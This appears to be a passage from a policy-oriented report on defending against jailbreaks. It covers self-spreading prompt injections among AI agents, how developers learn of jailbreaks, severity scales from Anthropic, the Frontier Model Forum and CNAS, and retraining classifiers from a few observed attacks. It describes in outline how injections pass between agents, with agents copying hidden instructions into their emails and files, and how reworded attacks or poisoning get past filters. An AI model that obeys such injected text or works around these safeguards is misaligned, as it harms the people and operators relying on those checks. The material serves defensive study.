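Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets their condition. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which the defender controls only a few agents. When one of these agents receives infectious material, it produces a harmless "cure" that other agents will select from memory over the original. The cure then spreads through the same conversations as the infection and protects agents the infection hasn't yet reached.

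Their analysis compares how often an agent with the cure converts an infected agent with how often an infected agent converts a cured one. If the first rate is higher, the infected share eventually falls to zero. For simplicity, the proof assumes that agents have unlimited histories and don't recover without help. Wu and colleagues also report that the cure works in 64-round simulations on the same kind of system that Gu and colleagues attacked.

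The infection could do a lot of damage in the meantime, because the cure can't start to spread until the infection reaches one of the defender's agents. If those make up one in 1,000 agents and agents meet at random, the earlier calculation for dangerous users applies to them too, so there is a 68% chance that the infection has reached at least one of them by the time it has reached 1,136 agents. More defending agents would shorten the delay. The approach also needs the owners of all the other agents to tolerate a cure that spreads by itself.

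### Evidence from 2026

Tests with newer models show that prompts can still spread between agents, and that simple measures can prevent much of this spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated office and household tasks in which each assistant served one person and had no direct contact with the others, but an attack still spread through the documents people exchanged. In larger simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60–80% of agents, in chains of up to eight steps. The main version of the attack only works if agents can send files to an outside server, so strict limits on outgoing connections would stop that version.

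Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested ideas and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. Harmful ones spread less readily than harmless ones, and the newest models tended to resist better, with exceptions. A brief warning in an agent's system prompt made it almost completely immune. None of the more than 150 variants the team tried against the warning infected more than one agent in a chain, according to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian-language report on the research. In the terms of Gu and colleagues, the warning lowers β. It also suits a rapid response because an operator can add it without retraining the model. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

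OpenAI found similar prompts in its own tests and disclosed them on 25 September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). They were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and agents copied them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations and plans to train future models not to reproduce such prompts.

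Field data come from Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) covers 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, in January and February 2026. It tracks how mentions of 47 capabilities, from ordinary programming tools to security exploits, moved between communities. Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. If a jailbreak spread that fast among the users in the illustration, a fix on day 7 would come after about 20,000 user-days of misuse instead of 1,725.

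That comparison needs a lot of caution, because mentioning a technique is different from using it or being taken over by it. Moltbook had also just opened, so some of the growth in mentions may have come from the site's own growth. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that agents with similar instructions from their owners might raise the same subjects independently.

The study's data don't show that injected prompts spread from agent to agent on Moltbook. The team estimated a basic reproduction number of 1.09 for mentions of prompt injection. A basic reproduction number is the average number of new cases that each case causes at the start of an outbreak, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. The team calculated it as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that mentioned the subject, in this case 1,586 of the 18,350 agents that mentioned any of the capabilities. As the team acknowledges, this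 formula gives a result above 1 whenever even one agent mentions the subject. When they shuffled the times of the posts, they also found that the timing of mentions of risky capabilities could be due to chance.

### Where the model is weak

The results depend heavily on the growth rate, which nobody knows for current jailbreaks. With a fix on day 7, total use is about 300 user-days if the number of users doubles every two days and about 20,600 if it doubles every 12 hours. The maximum number of users is just as uncertain but matters less when the fix comes early. Raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 increases total use by 6% with a fix on day 7 and more than triples it with a fix on day 14.

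Real growth could also be much slower than in these examples. The larger groups of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues followed in 2023 averaged only 24 sharing accounts over 208 days. This figure counts only people who posted a jailbreak, and many more may have used it without posting. But if the number of users doubled only once a month, ten users would produce about 76 user-days in a week, hardly more than the 70 with no growth. Most of the benefit of a fast response would then come from stopping the first users.

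Users also differ far more than the model allows. It counts a person who tries a jailbreak once a day the same as a paid service that sends hundreds of customers' questions through one account. Chance matters too when there are only ten users, since one popular post can put an outbreak days ahead of the average. Chance also affected the simulations of Code-Red, in which the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

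Differences between users matter especially when one person could cause a catastrophe. If a jailbreak begins on a criminal forum, dangerous people may be among the first to get it. If 20 people have the jailbreak after one day, and each has a one in 100 chance of being dangerous instead of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is about 18%. In that case, even a very fast fix would come too late to keep the jailbreak from that person, though it could still limit how long they had to use it.

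Finally, the model assumes that the response doesn't affect the spread. In practice, people learn from a public restriction that a jailbreak exists and that the developer takes it seriously. Suppose that the restriction in the illustration stops 80% of use from day 1, but the publicity cuts the doubling time from 24 hours to 12. By day 7, about 8,900 people know the prompt instead of 1,136, and total use is about 3,200 user-days, almost twice the 1,725 with no restriction and no publicity. The restriction increases total use if the publicity cuts the doubling time to less than about 15 hours.

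## Detecting a jailbreak and rating its severity

A developer can learn of a jailbreak by several routes, but outsiders know little about how long each one takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain in AI Frontiers that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly developers respond. The causes of delay and what each route tends to miss are easier to identify.

### How a developer finds out

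Reviewing logs works best against popular jailbreaks. If the library's staff read a random 1% of all conversations and always recognise the jailbreak, the chance that they have seen it after n uses is 1 − 0.99^n. If the number of users doubles every day, as in the earlier illustration, that chance is 13% after one day and 64% after three. If only one careful person has the jailbreak and uses it once a day, the chance is only 26% after 30 days.

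Checking every log with a classifier works better than reading logs at random, but a jailbreak that got past the classifier used during the conversation may also get past the one that checks the log, especially if engineers trained both on the same examples. Outside reports and automated searches for unfamiliar attacks can both reduce this problem.

Reviewers can search only the logs that still exist. If the library deletes conversations after 30 days and learns of a jailbreak 40 days after its first use, staff can't see the first ten days, which may include the finder's early attempts. Keeping logs longer would help, but businesses that send confidential material to a model often want it deleted sooner. A developer that insists on keeping it may lose customers.

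Bug bounties, which pay researchers for the flaws they report, can uncover a jailbreak before criminals have it. But researchers may have to wait to be accepted before they can submit anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounties to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product or type of attack. Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty's dates or scope has to look for another way to report it.

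A busy programme also needs a way to sort its reports, because a serious one could otherwise wait behind many minor ones. According to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, the company receives hundreds of submissions a month and ranks them with its own scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework.

Researchers can report through an open channel without waiting to be accepted. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that manages reporting programmes. The delay depends on when someone reads the report. If a researcher writes at six on Friday evening to an address that staff check from nine on Monday morning, the message goes unread for 63 hours. If the number of people using the jailbreak doubles every day, it grows about sixfold in that time.

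Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback forms in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe the jailbreak that produced it. Google's staff could therefore learn that one answer was harmful without learning that the same jailbreak produces hundreds of others. A separate form for unlawful content carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

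Watching public forums can be quick when the finder posts there immediately, but it misses private groups and paid services. One private Discord group kept a family of jailbreaks to itself for more than three months in 2023. Other companies can catch some of what forum monitoring misses. For example, CNAS reports that US officials heard within days of Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it.

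### Why reports stall

Barton-Cooper came across his jailbreak in September 2025 while building research software for another purpose. He needed two or three hours to get it working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time. Informing the developers took far longer. He used official channels where he could find them and informal ones otherwise. Some developers fixed the problem, while others later released new models that were still vulnerable.

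xAI, which had sent him only an automated reply, may have been among those that acted. When he tested newer Grok models, they resisted the jailbreak much better, but he couldn't establish whether the company had used his report or had improved its safeguards for other reasons. A researcher in that position can't tell when it is safe to publish.

Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, so it knows whom to contact. But he and Barton-Cooper write that developers dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

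Legal worries may discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks and developers from responding. Researchers usually break a developer's usage policy when they probe a model for harmful answers, and the protections that companies offer to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Developers may fear that a written record of a known risk would help someone sue them for negligence, as legal scholars warned in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony is evidence that liability concerns the company, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored a report for that reason, since reports could also go unanswered because safety teams are understaffed.

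Outside pressure seems to make reporting channels more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber channel to the US government's intervention over Fable 5. But the channel does not pay researchers, and Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate and well-paid way to report jailbreaks may be tempted to sell them on the black market.

### Telling several developers at once

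If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, having to report it to each company separately adds further delay. One company may finish its fix before another has read the report, and users can move to the model that is still vulnerable.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members signed a private agreement in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* announced in February 2026 that the core sharing mechanism was in place. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for figures on how much members use it.

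They would prefer an independent clearinghouse that accepts reports all year, grades them on a common standard, and notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, and it would release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the centre's process, though developers can choose whether to take part.

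CNAS wants the US government to do much of this itself. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency would jointly receive reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, and decide what could safely be published. They would also meet with developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

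Either body could save days by contacting everyone at once and settle disputes about severity by running the jailbreak itself. But it would also hold many working jailbreaks, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from any single researcher.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Some bypasses aren't rated; for example, getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count because Anthropic publishes those prompts anyway.

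Staff score a jailbreak on four axes, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if only an expert could pick out the useful answers from the useless ones.
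- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works for a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already has the jailbreak needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

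Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that only an experienced prompt writer can use may still produce answers that help an expert hacker.

Staff add up the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. If capability gain is zero, they record CJS-0 and stop. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores suits this scale because the underlying factors multiply. A jailbreak that is three times as useful to attackers and reaches three times as many of them could do about nine times as much harm.

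Staff may raise the initial level but may not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible grounds for raising it and allows others:

- A particular answer is dangerous enough to require a response on its own, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.
- No fix is available in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model.
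- Attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses, making the overall risk much worse.

The second ground for raising a jailbreak's severity level is that it is expected to stay usable for a long time. A jailbreak that will take months to fix moves up, while an equally useful one that engineers can block the same day may keep its initial level.

The rule against lowering a level partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern that developers grade their own failures and have an incentive to be lenient. A developer can't lower the level once the scores are totalled, but it can still choose low scores. Capability gain leaves the most room for this because a zero there determines the result by itself, and outsiders can't easily challenge that zero unless they have the jailbreak too.

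### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw, and the severity rating depends on when this happens. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw, the jailbreak would give an attacker something new and would rate as more severe. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

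A CJS rating is therefore valid only for a particular date. The rule against staff lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, since otherwise a severe rating from 2021 could never fall to zero.

The baseline also depends on other companies' models. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 look for those that many models can find. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so the jailbreak's rating would fall even though Fable 5 was no safer. That is reasonable for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead a government trying to judge the total danger, because two poorly protected models might each make the other's jailbreaks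 look minor.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a similar scale, its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* notes its close resemblance to Anthropic's draft but does not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

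The Forum also scores jailbreaks on four axes, each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and capability scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. The combined scores give a final rating from low to critical. Anthropic's draft scores capability gain up to 4 and uses numbered levels for its results.

According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets the top score of 3 for scope if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without being redesigned. It scores 3 for deployment if a novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort, and 0, the lowest score, if an expert has to guide the model throughout. It scores 3 for discovery if anyone can look it up, and 0 if finding it takes a great deal of paid computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure.

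A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It scores 0 if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. A jailbreak that removes all the safeguards from an old, weak model seems to qualify for both scores. The Forum probably intends it to score 0, since it treats capability gain as a limit on the other scores. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

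Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework as a way to rank jailbreaks and decide which to fix first. Neither Kumari nor Tom's Hardware mentions a response time for any rating, so two developers could agree that a jailbreak is critical and still take very different amounts of time to fix it.

Kumari also reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, as well as the jailbreak technique. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a chatbot but a serious problem in an agent that can open customer records. The operator of such an agent therefore needs to know more than the jailbreak's rating.

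### How CNAS treats spread

In June 2026, CNAS proposed its own four axes for the government to use. They cover more than cyberattacks and largely correspond to the axes of the other two scales.

| What staff assess | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works for | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Universality |
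| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

Diffusion is the axis most relevant to spread. CNAS asks how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to moderately skilled groups that share methods. It also distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, which readers only have to copy. In the earlier illustration, publishing the prompt would probably shorten the doubling time and raise the maximum number of users.

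A jailbreak's depth can change within days of its discovery. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found within hours a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to long agent tasks within days. A developer that rated only the first version would soon need to rate the jailbreak again.

CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a total. It recommends a stronger and faster response to higher risk, with options that range from fixing the jailbreak to limiting access to verified users or shutting off public access, but it sets no deadlines.

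### Testing the scales on two jailbreaks

The Forum's published ranges can be used to compare two hypothetical jailbreaks. The first is on a public website but works for only one kind of forbidden task. The second works for almost every kind of cyberattack, but a trusted researcher found it after an expensive search and has told only the developer. Both make the model about as useful as it would be without safeguards, and both take moderate skill to use.

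| Axis (0 to 3) | Narrow and public | Universal and secret | Universal, after a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total | 8 | 8 | 11 |

The first two totals are equal because a point for scope counts the same as a point for discovery, though the Forum's special treatment of capability gain might change the final ratings. Anthropic's draft would produce a similar tie if breadth and discoverability have the same maximum score, but staff could then raise either level at their discretion.

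People are already copying the public jailbreak, so the developer should block it within hours, and a simple filter for one kind of task may be enough. The developer has more time to fix the secret one thoroughly, but that fix becomes more urgent if the jailbreak leaks. CNAS's approach shows this difference because staff would record high diffusion for the public jailbreak and high universality for the secret one. A developer using either of the additive scales could do the same by checking the discovery score separately when it sets a deadline.

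Secrecy is also difficult to judge. Anthropic gives the full discoverability score to a jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak fits both descriptions. He kept the prompt private, but he had needed only a few hours to make it work, and the researcher known as Pliny independently arrived at a similar one. The higher score seems safer in such a case, because the reporter's discretion doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same jailbreak. A developer that discovers a jailbreak in an unknown user's traffic has even less reason to assume that nobody else has it.

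### When the law requires a report

A severe rating doesn't by itself require a developer to notify a government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety information from formal reports of qualifying incidents. The main laws define these incidents mostly by the harm they cause.

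Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that has caused no harm would not normally qualify.

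New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely, so a harmless jailbreak is unlikely to qualify there either.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health. These duties generally begin only once a jailbreak has contributed to such an outcome.

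A developer that finds a dangerous jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm can therefore usually decide for itself whom to tell. The Forum's agreement gives members a way to tell other companies, but membership is voluntary. Even after harm has occurred, a jailbreak could spread widely before the legal deadlines pass. California allows 15 days, but the jailbreak in the earlier illustration reached 94% of its eventual users within two weeks.

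## Retraining a filter from a few observed attacks

A developer that has a copy of a new jailbreak needs a fix that also stops the versions users will write next. Users can easily get around a block on the exact text, but waiting to collect hundreds of examples would give the jailbreak time to spread. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could build a broad fix from a handful of examples, or even one. Anthropic's 2025 procedure for updating its classifiers follows the same approach.

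Peng and colleagues assumed that some jailbreaks will succeed, because defences meant to withstand every attack had a poor record. Outsiders had publicly broken even leading ones within hours of release, and image-recognition researchers had made limited progress on a similar problem despite a decade of work and thousands of papers. The team therefore studied how well a developer can limit the damage by watching for jailbreaks and adapting the safeguards after each one.

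### From one example to a thousand variants

The method depends on proliferation, which means generating many variants of an observed jailbreak by machine. It works as follows:

1. The developer finds at least one successful jailbreak of a given kind.
2. Engineers give it to a language model along with a different forbidden request. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new jailbreak that applies the strategy to that request.
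3. They repeat this about 1,000 times for each strategy, spread evenly over many forbidden requests.
4. They combine the original jailbreaks and the variants with harmless requests from real users, and train a defence to tell the two groups apart.
5. They adjust the defence so that it doesn't block many more harmless requests than before.

In the library example, engineers would start with the text that revealed the murderer in one novel, and the language model would apply the same trick to other books. A classifier trained only on the original might just block questions about that novel. After training on a thousand variants, it would recognise a jailbreak by the trick, since the novel's title would no longer help.

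Peng and colleagues retrained their input classifier on about 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and an equal number of harmless requests. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged. They then set the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, so that it refused the same share of requests in the training data as before. Any fall in attack success therefore had to come from better distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless requests, not from blocking more of both.

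Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote the variants, often strayed from the original jailbreak. Some variants kept the form of an attack but asked for something fairly harmless. A classifier that learns to treat these as jailbreaks may start to block harmless requests with a similar form.

### The benchmark

To compare defences, the team built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench. It covers six families of attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, each behind the input classifier Llama Guard 2. The team left out many-shot jailbreaking for GPT-4o, where it never worked.

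The team ran each attack on 100 forbidden requests to produce examples for the defences, and on 100 new requests to test the defences against familiar attacks. For another 100 requests, they altered each attack as a user might after a filter blocked the original.

The benchmark also measures how often each defence refuses harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real queries to ChatGPT. Automatic filters had removed inappropriate queries from the data that Peng and colleagues used. If any jailbreaks got past the filters, the defences learned to treat them as harmless. *JailbreaksOverTime*, which also used WildChat, says the collection probably contained jailbreaks and reports a search for them by reading 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic answers.

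### Five ways to use the variants

The team compared five defences, all of which used the same examples and variants.

| Defence | How it uses the jailbreaks and variants | Performance on altered attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns | A language model writes a pattern to match each one, and the filter blocks any request that fits a pattern | Much worse than on familiar attacks |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical classifier sorts requests by lists of numbers that represent their meaning | Much worse than on familiar attacks |
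| Classifier with examples | The input classifier receives the five most similar ones alongside each new request | Holds up better than patterns or embeddings |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Further training changes the input classifier itself | Best of the five |
| Added reminder | A language model writes short reminders of the rules, and the system adds one to each request before it reaches the main model | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

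Text patterns match exact characters, so they catch copied jailbreaks but often miss reworded ones. An embedding classifier should tolerate rewording, since texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But some of the alterations disguised the text itself, which probably changed the numbers too.

The two defences that use Llama Guard start with a language model that can already recognise many harmful requests. That may be why they cope better with altered attacks. The new examples only have to extend what the classifier can do, while a pattern or an embedding classifier has to be built entirely from them. A reminder leaves the decision to the main model and may help even if it doesn't fit the attack closely, which could explain its better results on some altered attacks.

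### What one example achieved

After one example of each kind of attack, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for altered ones. This left 0.4% and 6.4% of the original rates. Peng and colleagues also report the cuts as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15.

These percentages are relative to the success rate before the update. If a familiar attack and its altered version had each worked half the time, they would now work about 0.2% and 3.2% of the time. That is a large improvement, but users can keep trying. Someone who made 20 independent attempts with altered attacks would have a 48% chance of at least one success, compared with about 4% for familiar attacks.

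Text patterns also did well on familiar attacks, with a reduction of more than 15-fold after one example. If people are copying a jailbreak word for word, a developer could use text patterns to block it while training a classifier to catch variants.

Much of the fine-tuned classifier's success came from proliferation, the generation of variants of each observed attack. With one observed example per strategy and no variants, the average success rate across familiar and altered attacks was 12%. With 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variants, it fell to about 1.3%. The team kept the training sets the same size by repeating the observed examples in the one without variants, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

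The other defences gained less from variants, which roughly halved the attack success rate for text patterns and the embedding classifier but made little difference for the added reminder. Without variants, however, the reminder did better than text patterns or the fine-tuned classifier. The reminder might therefore be useful in the first hours, before engineers have generated and checked a large training set.

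Using a more capable model to write variants helped less than generating more variants. Peng and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady across the models in between, and the other defences barely benefited. The team suggests that the results may also depend on how varied the model's output is and how often it refuses to write jailbreaks.

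All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system, though the team considered the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned classifier caused the smallest increase, probably in part because it was trained on WildChat, which was also the source of the harmless test requests. The original Llama Guard 2 had most likely never been trained on WildChat. A developer could get a similar benefit by training on its own traffic, but users with unusual needs might still be refused more often than average.

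### What the benchmark leaves open

Peng and colleagues' benchmark starts after a jailbreak has been detected. They assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak once the answer has gone out, perhaps with a slow classifier or a human reviewer, but not in time to stop it. In their experiments, they used a language model to label which attacks had succeeded and treated its labels as correct. A real developer has to find the jailbreak in ordinary traffic before retraining a filter on it.

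The team also measured speed by the number of examples a defence needs rather than in hours, but needing fewer examples does save time. If staff read a random 1% of conversations, as in the earlier example, they can expect to see one copy of the jailbreak after about 100 uses and 25 copies after about 2,500. If the number of users doubles daily, as in the earlier illustration, total use reaches 100 after three days and 2,500 after about seven and a half. A defence that works from one example can therefore start more than four days sooner than one that needs 25.

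The factor of 240 is a rough estimate. The test of familiar attacks covered about 1,700 combinations of model, attack and forbidden request. Even if all of them had succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes, so a few more or fewer would change the factor a lot. The finding that the attacks almost stopped working is much more reliable than the exact figure.

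The models and attacks tested are now old. A stronger language model might write better variants, but a jailbreak that gets past today's safeguards may be harder to generalise from than the attacks of 2024. The experiments covered only defences that act on the request, while developers now screen answers as well. Peng and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to stop.

Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones against the updated filter. They also didn't test attackers who knew how the defence worked, and they called for research on the problem. *Rapid Poison* (2026) has since shown that such attackers can corrupt the retrained classifier so that it blocks harmless requests or lets jailbreaks through.

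### When repair after the fact is enough

Peng and colleagues write that rapid response works in practice only if the developer finds jailbreaks before malicious people exploit them, which is easier if most finders are well-meaning and use similar methods. The developer also has to test and release updates quickly, using a defence that still works when attackers adapt.

The most important condition for relying on retraining is that a single failure does little harm. If one answer could cause serious damage, even the fastest retraining may come too late, because it learns from attacks that have already succeeded. The developer would then also need other protection, possibly including a temporary restriction on access.

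Retraining also helps more when an attack takes a long time. If a fraud takes hundreds of exchanges over several weeks, an update in the first week can stop most of it. Developers also benefit if people first try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, because this may reveal the method before anyone uses it for something more dangerous. Developers can improve their own monitoring and procedures, but they have much less influence over how people misuse their models.

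### What sets off the next update

A filter needs repeated retraining to stay effective. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective as jailbreaks change, but that they change slowly enough for a classifier that keeps learning to follow most of the changes. To catch sudden changes, the paper added a monitor that looks for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, whatever the wording. The monitor was less accurate than the regularly retrained classifier on familiar kinds of jailbreak, so it works better alongside the classifier than as a replacement.

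Later systems try to notice new attacks by themselves. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, start an update whenever a request looks unfamiliar. Their classifier, built on the small language model GPT-2, represents each request x as a list of numbers, f(x). The system then measures how far the request is from the average safe request and the average unsafe request in the training data:

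d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how the training requests vary around the averages, so a difference counts for less if those requests often differ in the same way. If a request is too far from both averages, the system treats it as unfamiliar and updates the classifier with LoRA.

In tests with ten types of jailbreak, the classifier reached its best performance after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Harder types took up to 38 updates. Each update used a single jailbreak and took about 0.6 seconds of training, so computing time is unlikely to be the main delay.

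The team also checked whether the updates damaged the classifier's performance on ordinary prompts. The classifier kept an F1 score of 85%, compared with 80% for the larger version of Llama Guard. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier blocks. But about two-thirds of the test prompts were unsafe, so a classifier that blocked everything would also score about 80% if the team calculated F1 for unsafe prompts in the usual way. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many harmless users the updates would affect.

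The tests of adaptation also used only jailbreaks that the detector had caught, 992 of the original 1,050. They included no harmless requests in the same unusual formats, so the classifier could have succeeded by blocking the format. In deployment, an unfamiliar request might simply be in a language that the training data lacked. The team's preferred threshold flags about 1% of requests like those in the training data. On a service with a million such requests a day, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to decide which unfamiliar requests were attacks.

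AdaptiveGuard's detector can also miss harmful requests that look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AdaptiveGuard with a competing system that the team built for the security company Sangfor. On two kinds of misinformation written as plain text, the detector flagged none of the examples, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores were about 19% and 70%. These were new kinds of harmful content, not jailbreaks in the usual sense. On four other threats, including three jailbreak techniques, the detector flagged only 20–60% of the examples. The team had an interest in showing AdaptiveGuard's weaknesses, but it let AdaptiveGuard train on all the examples for those four threats, including the ones the detector had missed.

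The safeguards in *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) are written instructions that a language model applies to each conversation. When a separate, general-purpose safety classifier flags a conversation that these instructions missed, a language model writes harder versions of the conversation, much as in proliferation. The system then broadens an existing instruction or adds a new one, and it reverses the change if the F1 score falls. Staff can inspect written instructions more easily than changes to a classifier's parameters.

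On 100 conversations about ethics, the system found eight gaps, wrote 24 test cases and made five changes, which raised F1 from 86% to 93%. The gaps and the final score seem to come from the same conversations, so the gain on new traffic could be smaller. Ming and colleagues point out that if the general check also misses an attack, nothing triggers an update. The result is weak evidence that the method works against jailbreaks, because the test used everyday conversations, and Broadhurst and colleagues leave sophisticated jailbreaks to future work.

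### Storing attacks instead of retraining

A developer can also store past attacks and look up the most similar ones when a new request arrives. One of the five defences in *Rapid Response* gave its classifier examples this way. The main advantage is speed, since adding an example requires no training.

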